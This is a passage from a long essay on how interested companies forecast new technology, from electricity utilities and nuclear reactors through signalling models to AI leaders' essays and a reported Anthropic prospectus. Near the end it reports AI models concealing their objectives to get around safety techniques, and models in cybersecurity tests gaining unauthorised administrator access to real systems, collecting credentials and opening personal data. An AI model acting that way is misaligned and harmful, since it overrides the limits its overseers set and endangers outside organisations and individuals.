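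Publicity was probably not the main reason for the act. The Center for Biological Diversity (2022) credits the act to the findings of the federal inquiry, but it was petitioning for a new inquiry into electricity companies and had reason to stress what the old one achieved. The inquiry also covered much more than propaganda. After it began and before the act passed, the utility empire of Samuel Insull, who had controlled the National Electric Light Association, collapsed. The collapse drew attention to holding companies that had looted their subsidiaries, and the act's main provisions dealt with this kind of abuse. *Economic Aspects of the Federal Government's Power Program* (Jenness, 1938), a business school thesis written soon after the act, has about five pages on holding companies and one on propaganda, which seems about the right proportion.

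The exposure still mattered, because it damaged public trust in the companies shortly before they needed it. No one can tell how many votes in Congress this changed. The act reorganised the electricity industry but left it in private ownership, which was what the companies had most wanted to protect.

### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast about nuclear power came from a government official. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan. His agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

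Some defenders of the nuclear industry believe Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which no commercial power station yet uses. Ordinary reactors use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Atomic Industrial Forum argued this most fully in 1980, pointing out that Strauss championed a fusion programme he could not mention because it was still secret.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, makes a better case that Strauss meant fission. Wellock found nothing about fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech, and the staff's suggestions for the speech dealt with the civilian reactor programme. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He answered that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme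 in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

The electricity companies should not be blamed for the phrase "too cheap to meter", which they disliked from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make prices harder to explain, and looked forward to many more customers "with a meter in each and every one". Companies that charged by the meter had an interest in denying that meters would disappear, but they were correct, because even if fuel were free, customers would still have had to pay for the power stations and wires. Strauss had told the science writers that he was making predictions as a private person and not for his agency.

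Reactor manufacturers also promoted visions of the future. General Electric sponsored *A Is for Atom*, a 1953 animated film, and demonstrated nuclear fusion in its pavilion at the 1964 New York World's Fair. In a 1959 interview quoted in *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise 2024), the company's head, Ralph Cordiner, called the atom "the power of the future". The film and the pavilion show what the company wanted people to believe, but its dealings with Congress and its customers better explain how nuclear power came to be built.

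### A limit on liability

General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without protection against the cost of an accident, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history for the Department of Energy. Charles Weaver, a Westinghouse vice president, testified that "we cannot risk the financial stability of our company" for a relatively small project.

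Congress gave them the protection in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act passed with little controversy or discussion, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. It required reactor owners to buy a limited amount of private insurance, and the government added up to $500 million of cover for each accident, free of charge. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, puts the total limit on liability for a commercial reactor accident at $560 million.

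Weaver's testimony is consistent with a sincere belief that reactors were safe, since a company can think an accident extremely unlikely and still refuse to risk its existence on that judgment. But the refusal showed that the manufacturers took the worst case seriously, which the public would not have learned from an animated film.

The limit on liability was a subsidy, but its size is very uncertain because there have been too few severe accidents to estimate how often they happen. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that the subsidy totalled about $14 billion up to 2005, based on the lowest estimate in their survey. That is slightly more than the $12.7 billion that the Atomic Energy Commission is known to have spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. Another estimate in the survey is $233 billion by 1990.

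Gillespie and colleagues consider the limit both essential and effective. Most of the evidence that it was essential comes from companies that wanted it, but their refusal to sell without it was believable, because an accident might cost them far more than a reactor was worth to them. The evidence that it was effective is weaker. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) lists nine reactor orders from 1955 to 1957 and only six in the five years after the act. The limit may have been necessary for a nuclear industry, but it did not create a market by itself.

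Congress intended the limit on the nuclear industry's liability to be temporary but has kept extending it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the owners of all 95 covered reactors would now have to contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. Their payments and private insurance would together provide about $16.3 billion. The industry therefore now pays for most of the cover that the government once gave it, though its liability is still limited.

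### Reactors at a fixed price

In the early 1960s electricity companies were content with coal, and most people in industry and government expected nuclear power to become competitive only in the 1970s. Then in December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a reactor at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity, with no government subsidy. Coal plants cost between $110 and $160 per kilowatt, and nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal. Under these "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer designed and built the whole plant and bore any extra cost.

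General Electric's price list for nuclear plants was also a forecast of their costs. The company offered a 300-megawatt plant for $45.6 million and a 1,000-megawatt plant for $103 million, more than three times the capacity for little more than twice the price. It expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, as larger turbines had been, and costs to fall as its engineers and workers gained experience.

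Some of its own experts doubted this. Karl Cohen, the company's most distinguished nuclear scientist, suggested in 1963 that it solve the problems of each reactor size before building a larger one. He later said that the early cost comparisons had rested "more on faith than on fact". The company ignored his advice. In 1966, before finishing its first 550-megawatt turnkey plant, it contracted to build two 1,065-megawatt reactors for the Tennessee Valley Authority, in a region with cheap coal.

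General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 plants on these terms, or 14 by some counts, and stopped offering the terms in 1966. Wise puts their combined loss at about a billion dollars. General Electric admitted to its shareholders in 1966 that construction costs had risen far above its estimates and that it expected further losses.

It is unclear how much of this loss the companies had planned. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the plants as loss leaders, which General Electric sold knowing it might lose a great deal of money in order to lead a new industry. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* adds that manufacturers later acknowledged they had lowered their prices slightly to open up the market. Wise puts more weight on their belief in economies of scale. Both explanations could be true, since a company that planned to lose some money on its first few plants could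 easily have underestimated how much.

The fixed prices led electricity companies to order reactors, which the liability limit had not done. The companies ordered 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. In the year and a half after the turnkey offers ended, they ordered 44 without a fixed price, which left them and their customers with the risk of higher costs. They had very little evidence of what a reactor would cost, because the first full-scale commercial plants were still under construction. Many took the turnkey prices as a guide to the real cost, but the manufacturers had been selling at a loss, and the later plants were far more expensive. A company that knew about the losses would have had good reason to wait.

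Sales talk was only one cause of the order boom. Demand for electricity was growing by about 7 percent a year, and coal faced new pollution rules and higher wages. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had paid for much of the research, was forecasting that nuclear power could supply half of the country's electricity by 2000. But orders reached this scale only after the manufacturers offered a price that made reactors look cheaper than coal.

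### Regulation welcomed, regulation resisted, liability limited

The three industries approached government differently because they had different things to lose. AT&T already faced thousands of competitors, antitrust suits and a Postmaster General who wanted its long-distance lines, so a supervised monopoly suited it well. For the owners of electricity holding companies, federal regulation meant break-up. The reactor manufacturers had only a small nuclear business to protect and could stay out of the market until Congress limited the risk, which gave them bargaining power that the telephone and electricity companies lacked.

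A company's attitude to regulation was a poor guide to whether the public would benefit from it. AT&T welcomed regulation partly because it ended competition, but many subscribers also wanted a single telephone system. Electricity companies opposed a law that addressed real abuses.

AT&T and the reactor manufacturers also had allies. State commissions and business subscribers wanted a single telephone system, and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted reactors. By 1935 President Roosevelt opposed the electricity companies, and their publicity had become part of the case against them. Perhaps a corporate vision changes policy mainly when it helps officials do what they already want to do. Three cases are too few to establish this, but General Motors' campaign for roads also fits the pattern.

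Readers may judge the electricity companies more harshly simply because investigators spent years documenting what they did. Investigators might have found just as much if they had examined Vail's advertising or the reactor manufacturers' price forecasts as closely.

General Electric and Westinghouse also differed from the others by staking a great deal of their own money on a forecast, yet it was still badly wrong. Their losses suggest that they believed in nuclear power's future, or at least were eager to lead the industry, but an electricity company deciding whether to order a reactor in 1967 needed an accurate estimate of its cost.

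## What an interested speaker's forecast can tell its audience

An electricity company that read General Electric's reactor price list in 1966 knew that the manufacturer wanted to sell reactors and that few people understood them better. General Electric was an interested speaker, meaning one who gains if the audience believes or acts on a statement. The public is often in the same position with new technologies, because the people building them know the most about them. Economists have worked out fairly exactly how much an audience can learn from such a speaker, but companies often violate the assumptions behind these results.

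### How far a claim should move belief

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new battery will halve the cost of storing electricity within ten years. This probability, held before the company has spoken, is the prior. The company that makes the battery then announces that costs will indeed halve. How far the listener should move depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability that the company would make this announcement if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one multiplication:

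*odds after the announcement = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

If the company is certain to make the announcement whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 20 percent. The common objection that a company would say that anyway may well be right, but it only gives listeners a reason to return to their earlier belief, not to believe the opposite. To go below 20 percent, they would need grounds for thinking that the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false, which might be true of a firm that makes bold claims only when it is running out of money.

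Most companies probably show some restraint. Suppose this one would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability from 20 percent to about 27 percent. Equivalently, out of 100 such batteries, 20 will succeed and 80 will not. The companies will announce success for 18 of the 20 and 48 of the 80, so 18 of the 66 announcements will be true.

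With these numbers, the company's silence is more informative than its claim. The company stays quiet with probability 0.1 if the forecast is true and 0.4 if it is false, so a listener who notices the silence should lower their estimate that the forecast is true from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

When the company repeats itself or a competitor agrees, the listener can multiply by 1.5 again only if each speaker's chance of making the claim depends on the truth alone, and not on what the others have said. Five announcements that met this condition would take the listener to about 65 percent. But companies that sell the same kind of battery have the same interest and read the same reports, so the later announcements add much less.

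Nobody can measure the 0.9 and the 0.6, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the probability that the company would make the forecast even if it were false is 0.8, the listener's estimate should rise only to 22 percent. The rule is useful mainly because it prompts people to ask what the company would have said if the forecast were false. It covers only the fact that the company made the claim. When a company gives reasons, listeners can check those for themselves. Nobody had to trust AT&T, for example, to see Theodore Vail's point about the value of a larger telephone network.

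### What a costly signal adds

A costly signal is an act or statement that would be too expensive for a speaker who did not believe it. Suppose the battery company can offer to refund its customers if costs do not halve, and would do so with probability 0.5 if its forecast were true and 0.1 if it were false. An offer then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.25 and the listener's probability that the forecast is true from 20 percent to about 56 percent. Half of the companies with true forecasts would still rather not take the risk, so the lack of an offer is only modest evidence against the forecast and lowers the listener's probability to about 12 percent.

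The best-known model of costly signals, which the economist Michael Spence published in 1974, is about education. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a version in which study costs able workers less than others. Suppose one worker produces 2, another produces 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A course costs the abler worker 0.5 and the weaker one 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has taken the course and 1 to everyone else, the abler worker gets 1.5 by taking it and 1 by skipping it. The weaker worker gets 1 either way, so has no reason to take it. The course therefore identifies the abler worker, even if it teaches nothing.

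If the course cost both workers the same, taking it would not distinguish them. Heavy spending by a company is similarly uninformative unless the company would lose more from it if the forecast were false. For this reason, General Motors' spending on the Futurama was a weak signal. The fixed-price contracts for nuclear plants were a much stronger signal because they would be profitable if construction costs fell as General Electric forecast, and ruinous if they did not.

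Wolitzky also lists the owner who sells shares in a private firm but keeps a large stake. Keeping shares costs more for an owner who privately thinks buyers are overpaying, so a large retained stake is decent evidence that the owner believes in the firm, though not that they believe any particular claim the firm has made publicly.

Even a very good signal that a company believes its forecast may be little evidence that the forecast is true. Workers in Spence's model know how productive they are, but a company forecasting twenty years ahead has only an opinion, and many of its staff may have joined because they already held it. Suppose the battery company's engineers would come to believe in their product with probability 0.9 if it were going to succeed and 0.6 if it were going to fail. Perfect proof of their sincerity would then raise the listener's estimate of the chance of success to 27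 percent, the same figure as after the ordinary announcement. Honest mistakes and lies count equally in the likelihood ratio, because both lead a company to make a false claim. The reactor manufacturers' cost forecast was probably, in large part, an honest mistake.

### Why interested speakers are vague

Most companies spend little on their visions beyond words and pictures. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make at no expense and that the audience cannot verify. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that an audience can still learn from it, using the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will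 claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing. Sobel (2007), in lecture notes also called *Cheap Talk*, points out that sellers therefore cannot use cheap talk to inform buyers about quality, since every seller wants buyers to think well of the product.

How much an audience can learn from a company's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the company wants them to believe as much as possible, or only somewhat more than the truth. When General Electric paid for cost overruns on its reactors, winning an order with an overly optimistic forecast would hurt the company as well as the customer. Once customers paid for the overruns, the company had more reason to want orders regardless of what the reactors would cost.

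Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied speakers who want to exaggerate, but only up to a point. In the simplest version of their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, such as the share of a research budget that a government ought to spend on a new technology. Only the speaker knows the number, and the audience chooses what share to spend after hearing the speaker's message. The audience wants to match the true number, while the speaker wants the audience to choose the true number plus a fixed amount, called the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the share spent and the share they wanted, so a large miss is much worse than a small one.

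If the audience believed exact figures, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who knew that the right number was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the audience subtracted 0.1 from whatever it heard, the speaker would say 0.7. Farrell and Rabin explain that this kind of simple discounting fails whatever amount the audience subtracts, because the speaker can always add it back.

Only two messages remain, "low" for numbers from 0 to 0.3 and "high" for numbers from 0.3 to 1. An audience that hears "low" acts on the midpoint of that range, 0.15, and one that hears "high" acts on 0.65. Suppose the true number is 0.25 and the speaker would like the audience to spend 0.35. Saying "high" would lead the audience to spend 0.65, which is 0.30 too much, while saying "low" leads it to spend 0.15, which is only 0.20 too little. The speaker therefore does better with the honest message. A speaker giving exact figures could always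 exaggerate slightly, but with two vague messages the only possible exaggeration is too big to be worthwhile.

A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare shows how to calculate the position of the line. A speaker whose number is exactly on the line must find both messages equally good. If the line is at *t*, the audience acts on either *t*/2 or (*t* + 1)/2. The speaker wants it to act on *t* plus the bias *b*, so *t* + *b* must be halfway between those two values, at *t*/2 + 1/4. Solving for *t* gives 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1. When the bias reaches 0.25, the line is at 0 and the "low" range disappears, so a speaker with that much bias or more cannot convey anything.

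Speakers with a smaller bias can use more messages. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so a third range does not fit when the bias is 0.1. The table gives the most informative outcome for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the audience's average squared miss.

| Speaker's bias | Usable messages | Audience's typical error |
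|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.29 |

The "low" message covers less than a third of the possibilities and the "high" message covers the rest. A speaker who wants high spending therefore gives more precise information when admitting that the right number is low. Companies' admissions against their own interest deserve attention for the same reason.

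The speaker's bias does not raise spending on average in this model, because the audience knows about the bias and allows for it. The audience spends 0.15 in 30 percent of cases and 0.65 in the other 70 percent, which averages 0.5, the same as the average of the true number. But the bias makes the forecast less informative, and this hurts the speaker too, who also dislikes large misses. A company known for exaggerating might therefore benefit from shedding that reputation.

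The audience can also ignore the speaker. The speaker then has no reason to say anything meaningful, which justifies the audience's cynicism. Game theorists call this babbling, and it is always a possible outcome. When the speaker's bias is 0.1, babbling raises the audience's typical error from 0.18 to 0.29. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language would rarely reach this outcome when the speaker has no reason to lie. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

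Vague wording is not always the honest vagueness of Crawford and Sobel's model. In that model, a "high" message conveys something only because the speaker would have said "low" in other circumstances. General Motors, by contrast, would probably have printed the same cautious wording in its Futurama brochure whatever it knew about the future of roads.

An interested speaker's comparisons can be more credible than its praise. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not mind which product the customer buys. Telling the customer that both are excellent achieves nothing, but the customer can believe the seller about which is better. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, an AI company's view on whether its models will help more with drug discovery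 or with teaching may be more informative than its view of AI as a whole, provided that it expects to earn about the same from either use.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the audience knows exactly how biased the speaker is and reasons perfectly about it. Real audiences usually know the direction of a company's bias but not its size. The model's speakers also have no aversion to lying, whereas Chung and Harbaugh found in experiments that most subjects had some limited aversion to it. They also found that decision makers partly discounted biased advice.

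### Facts that can be checked

Companies also hold facts that outsiders could verify, such as test results, accounts and order books. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of disclosing such facts to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. In their models, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

An audience that knows a company has test results can draw a conclusion if the company doesn't publish them. Suppose that every battery company has a test score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and wants buyers to think its score is high. If none published, buyers would assume an average score of 50, so every company with a score above 50 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then realise that the silent companies were all below 50 and assume an average of 25, so the companies with scores between 25 and 50 would publish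 too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can infer its score anyway.

The argument fails if buyers don't know whether a company has a score. Suppose that half of the companies have never run the test. A silent company might then have a bad score or no score. The process stops when buyers treat silence as a score of about 41, and every company with a lower score stays silent. Buyers therefore overrate a company with a score of 20 and underrate the companies that never ran the test, whose batteries average 50.

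Companies may also withhold results because publishing is expensive, because rivals would learn from the figures, or because the audience cannot check them or would not notice that they are missing. A company that refuses to publish may have an innocent reason, but outsiders should be able to understand it. For example, fear that competitors would copy a design may justify withholding a blueprint, but it is a poor reason to withhold the total cost.

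An audience can check much of what a forecast about 2045 is based on, including present costs, past rates of improvement and trial results, even though nobody can verify the forecast itself today. When reactor manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices in 1966, an electricity company could have asked why a manufacturer that expected costs to fall would no longer guarantee a price. General Electric told its shareholders part of the answer that year.

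Many corporate statements fall between cheap talk and verifiable fact. A company can lie in them, but it risks lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Sobel describes a version of the cheap-talk model in which the speaker's penalty grows the further a statement strays from the truth. Such penalties help explain why a company may speak more carefully in one place than in another.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

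In all these models, the truth is fixed before anyone speaks, but a company's forecast can change what happens. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, including Harro van Lente (1993) and Mads Borup and colleagues (2006), have studied how promises about technology affect its development. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) sums up their argument that a promise can attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the company more likely to fulfil it.

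In a related idea from game theory, a message is self-committing if the listener's belief in it gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, and each mainly wants to eat with the other. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. A company that announces a large factory may be in a similar position, since it will want to build the factory only if suppliers and customers believe the announcement and prepare for it.

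Suppose the battery has a 20 percent chance of success if investors ignore the company's announcement, and a 50 percent chance if they respond with enough money to hire the best engineers. A small investor cannot tell which estimate is right by studying the battery, and has to guess what other investors will do. Even an announcement that the company was certain to make, with a likelihood ratio of 1, can therefore change the battery's prospects, though it gives investors no new information about the battery.

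How much people's belief in a forecast helps it come true depends on the obstacles. Vail's single telephone system needed the agreement of legislators, regulators and subscribers, so persuading them helped create it. The rush of reactor orders, by contrast, did not make the plants cheap to build. Barkett reports the theory but does not measure the effect, which probably varies widely between technologies.

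A forecast that comes true because people believed it may still have been a poor guide to policy. The investors who gave the battery a 50 percent chance might have done more good by funding something else. An official deciding whether to support a technology therefore needs estimates of what would happen with and without the support, but companies usually publish only one forecast.

### Several audiences and difficult subjects

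Crawford and Sobel's speaker addresses one audience, but a chief executive who publishes an essay addresses customers, investors, employees, competitors and officials at once, and they may react differently. For example, an AI company that exaggerates its models' abilities may please investors but alarm regulators.

According to Wolitzky, a speaker with opposite biases towards two audiences can be more credible in public than in private. Suppose a company wants investors to act on the true number plus 0.3, and regulators to act on the true number minus 0.3. Both biases exceed 0.25 in size, so the company could not convey anything to either group in a private meeting. In public, both groups hear the same message, and any exaggeration that helps with the investors does more harm with the regulators. If the company cares equally about each group, it does best by reporting the true number.

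This protection disappears when the company has the same incentive with every audience. A hopeful essay about curing diseases may attract investors and recruits and also make officials friendlier, in which case the company has no reason to hold back in front of any of them. The protection is also weak when the company can speak to each group separately and tell each one whatever suits the company best, unless somebody compares the versions.

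Barkett raises a deeper objection to treating the essays of AI leaders as signals from people with fixed interests. In his view, an executive who writes about the future of civilisation also creates the role of authorised steward of the technology, and acquires new interests with it. This seems plausible, but Barkett's evidence is a close reading of two essays, which cannot show whether readers accept the role. If they do, the speaker's bias comes partly from earlier speeches, and the audience would have to keep revising its estimate of that bias.

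Crawford and Sobel's model may also make the audience's position look better than it is, because the audience only has to find one number. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) consider decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown. They identify an outcome in which the expert gets exactly what she would have chosen herself. This outcome is efficient, so it is not necessarily bad for the audience. A government choosing among hundreds of possible rules for AI is closer to this situation than to Crawford and Sobel's. If it relies on a company for advice on which rules would work, it may adopt the ones the company would have written for itself.

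## What AI leaders tell the public and what they tell investors

The heads of AI companies publish forecasts for the public on their personal websites, where they risk little more than embarrassment if they are wrong. If their companies sell shares, they must also describe the technology to investors, who can sue over false statements. Anthropic published such a description in October 2026, so readers can now compare what one company tells the public with what it tells investors.

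### Two essays from 2024

On 23 September 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words. It made the news for saying that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two thousand days from then would end in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038, so the forecast covers most of a decade. Altman also made broader forecasts, that within a couple of decades people would do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents, and that most jobs would change more slowly than people expected.

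The next month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about ten times as long. He assumes that "powerful AI" will arrive, perhaps as early as 2026, and describes what could happen in the following five to ten years if everything goes right. He pictures this AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's most detailed forecast is about biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

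Amodei gives several reasons for expecting a large speed-up. The same few researchers often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time. These are decent reasons to think that more ingenuity would help, but they don't establish that the speed-up would be tenfold. Amodei is also very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments on cells take days or weeks and experiments on people can take years.

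The later parts of the essay go well beyond medicine. Barkett lists a doubled human lifespan, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa reaching China's level within a decade, and a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy, which Amodei calls "eternal 1991". Amodei warns that everything he writes could easily be wrong. His predictions will be hard to check, because the five to ten years start only when powerful AI arrives, and people would first have to agree that it has arrived.

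### How the visions changed

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman declared that "the takeoff has started." He predicted that systems that can work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He now expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, though he thought a much richer world could afford new policies to deal with this.

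Altman also wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", borrowing Lewis Strauss's phrase about electricity. He argues that automated factories will build data centres so cheaply that the cost of intelligence will fall close to the cost of electricity. But electricity is still metered, so his argument supports cheap intelligence better than it supports intelligence too cheap to meter. He used the phrase again in March 2026, when he also said, according to Fortune (2026), that the cognitive capacity inside data centres might exceed that of all the people outside them by late 2028.

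Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described a different future in a July 2025 letter called "Personal Superintelligence". He accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work centrally, and proposed to give each person an AI to serve their own goals. He expected people to use it mainly through smart glasses, which Meta sells. General Motors had similarly led visitors from its exhibit about life in 1960 into a car showroom.

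OpenAI's language later moved closer to Zuckerberg's. In October 2025 the company set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, instead described a "tandem" of people and machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interprets this as a retreat. OpenAI wrote that it wanted "systems that help people do more of what they choose". TechRadar noted that the company's new principles hardly mention artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI was founded to create.

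Altman does not seem to have become less confident about the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in July 2026 that he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade. He mostly changed what he said people would do in the new world. He may have done so because of new evidence about how people and AI work best together, or because the public disliked the earlier version. The texts alone don't show which.

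Anthropic's public statements became more alarming over the same period. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In his 2024 essay he had said that he and Anthropic would keep talking mostly about risks, because he thought risks were the only obstacle to a very good future. The warnings fit that plan, though their tone is much more alarming than the essay's.

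### Four moves in both essays

Barkett, of Columbia University, compared Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays and found the same four rhetorical moves in each. One is to distance themselves from prophecy while still making prophecies. Amodei says that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits, and criticises leaders who behave like prophets, but then forecasts the end of most diseases. Another is to present AI as the next stage of history. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of disputed research and investment to the words "deep learning worked".

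Altman and Amodei also admit dangers but quickly return to the benefits. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, "but the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to the future to deal with the risks. Finally, both men make their companies seem necessary without describing them as businesses. Barkett finds that neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and that "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

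Barkett's most useful finding is this silence about business, because readers can check it themselves and it concerns the interest they most need to know about. (He counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay. There are at least three, but that hardly affects his point.) His evidence that both men disclaim prophecy is weaker. His example from Altman is the same sentence about risks and a tremendous upside, in which Altman doesn't disclaim anything.

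Barkett is also rather hard on Amodei's caveats, which he thinks do nothing to narrow the claims that follow. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and much of his section on biology explains what would slow progress. These caveats would lower the expectations of a reader who expected a century of progress in a year.

The two companies compete and had good reasons to sound different, so Barkett infers that their shared position in the industry pushes their leaders towards the same kind of essay. He acknowledges that two essays are a small sample, and he doesn't compare them with hopeful essays by people who don't run AI companies. If a university biologist writing about AI and medicine would use the same techniques, then they are features of the genre and not evidence of the author's interest.

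### The essays beside the Futurama

General Motors put its name on its pavilion and spoke to the visitors inside. Altman and Amodei write on their own websites and address humanity in general, though their readers include customers, investors, recruits and officials. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), which compares many of Altman's statements to sales pitches, reports that nearly 600,000 people read his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. The Futurama gave about nine times as many rides in its first season, but news reports carried Altman's main claims far beyond the essay's readers.

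The Futurama showed 1960 as a finished place, and General Motors used the qualification "may well be like" only in its brochure. Altman presents the future as almost as settled. Although he is vague about some dates, he treats the direction as certain. Amodei describes a future that depends on everything going right. Both discuss dangers, including a threat to civilisation, whereas General Motors suggested no such threat from its express highways in 1939.

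Visitors to the Futurama had little to do except admire the roads and cars. Amodei asks more of his readers. He would like a group of experts to write a better version of his essay, and he hopes that an inspiring picture will "rally people to rise above their squabbles". Altman asks society to start discussing the limits within which people should be free to use AI. OpenAI also needs data centres, much as General Motors needed roads, and Altman made a more expensive request in another post, "Abundant Intelligence". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet* summarises the post as saying that AI should become as universal as electricity, and that this will take industrial infrastructure and massive investment.

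### Anthropic's prospectus

Barkett wants institutions to make AI companies appear in public as businesses, with interests that other people can contest. American law already does something similar when a company first sells shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of which is a prospectus describing the business to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and stated in the same short notice that it was not offering shares. The company published the prospectus on 26 October.

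Anthropic had to list its "risk factors", the things that could make its shares lose value. They fill 93 of 335 pages according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), and about 94 according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Length is a poor measure of danger, however. Few people expect Quantinuum's quantum computers to threaten humanity, yet the company used 50,400 words to describe its own risks.

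More unusually, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model, one that does not behave as its developers intend, could undermine the work meant to control it. Nolan also reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

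Some of the disclosures concern past incidents. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

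### Extreme or understated?

Mills calls these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan says much the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI companies' documents, came close to the opposite conclusion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as it could and played the danger down "quite a lot".

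The journalists and Mowshowitz disagree because they are comparing the prospectus with different things. The journalists compare it with other prospectuses, and in most of those the worst outcome is bankruptcy, so extinction stands out. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put it above 10 percent within the decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. The prospectus's phrase "could pose" is mild beside those figures, because it would also be true of a one-in-a-million risk.

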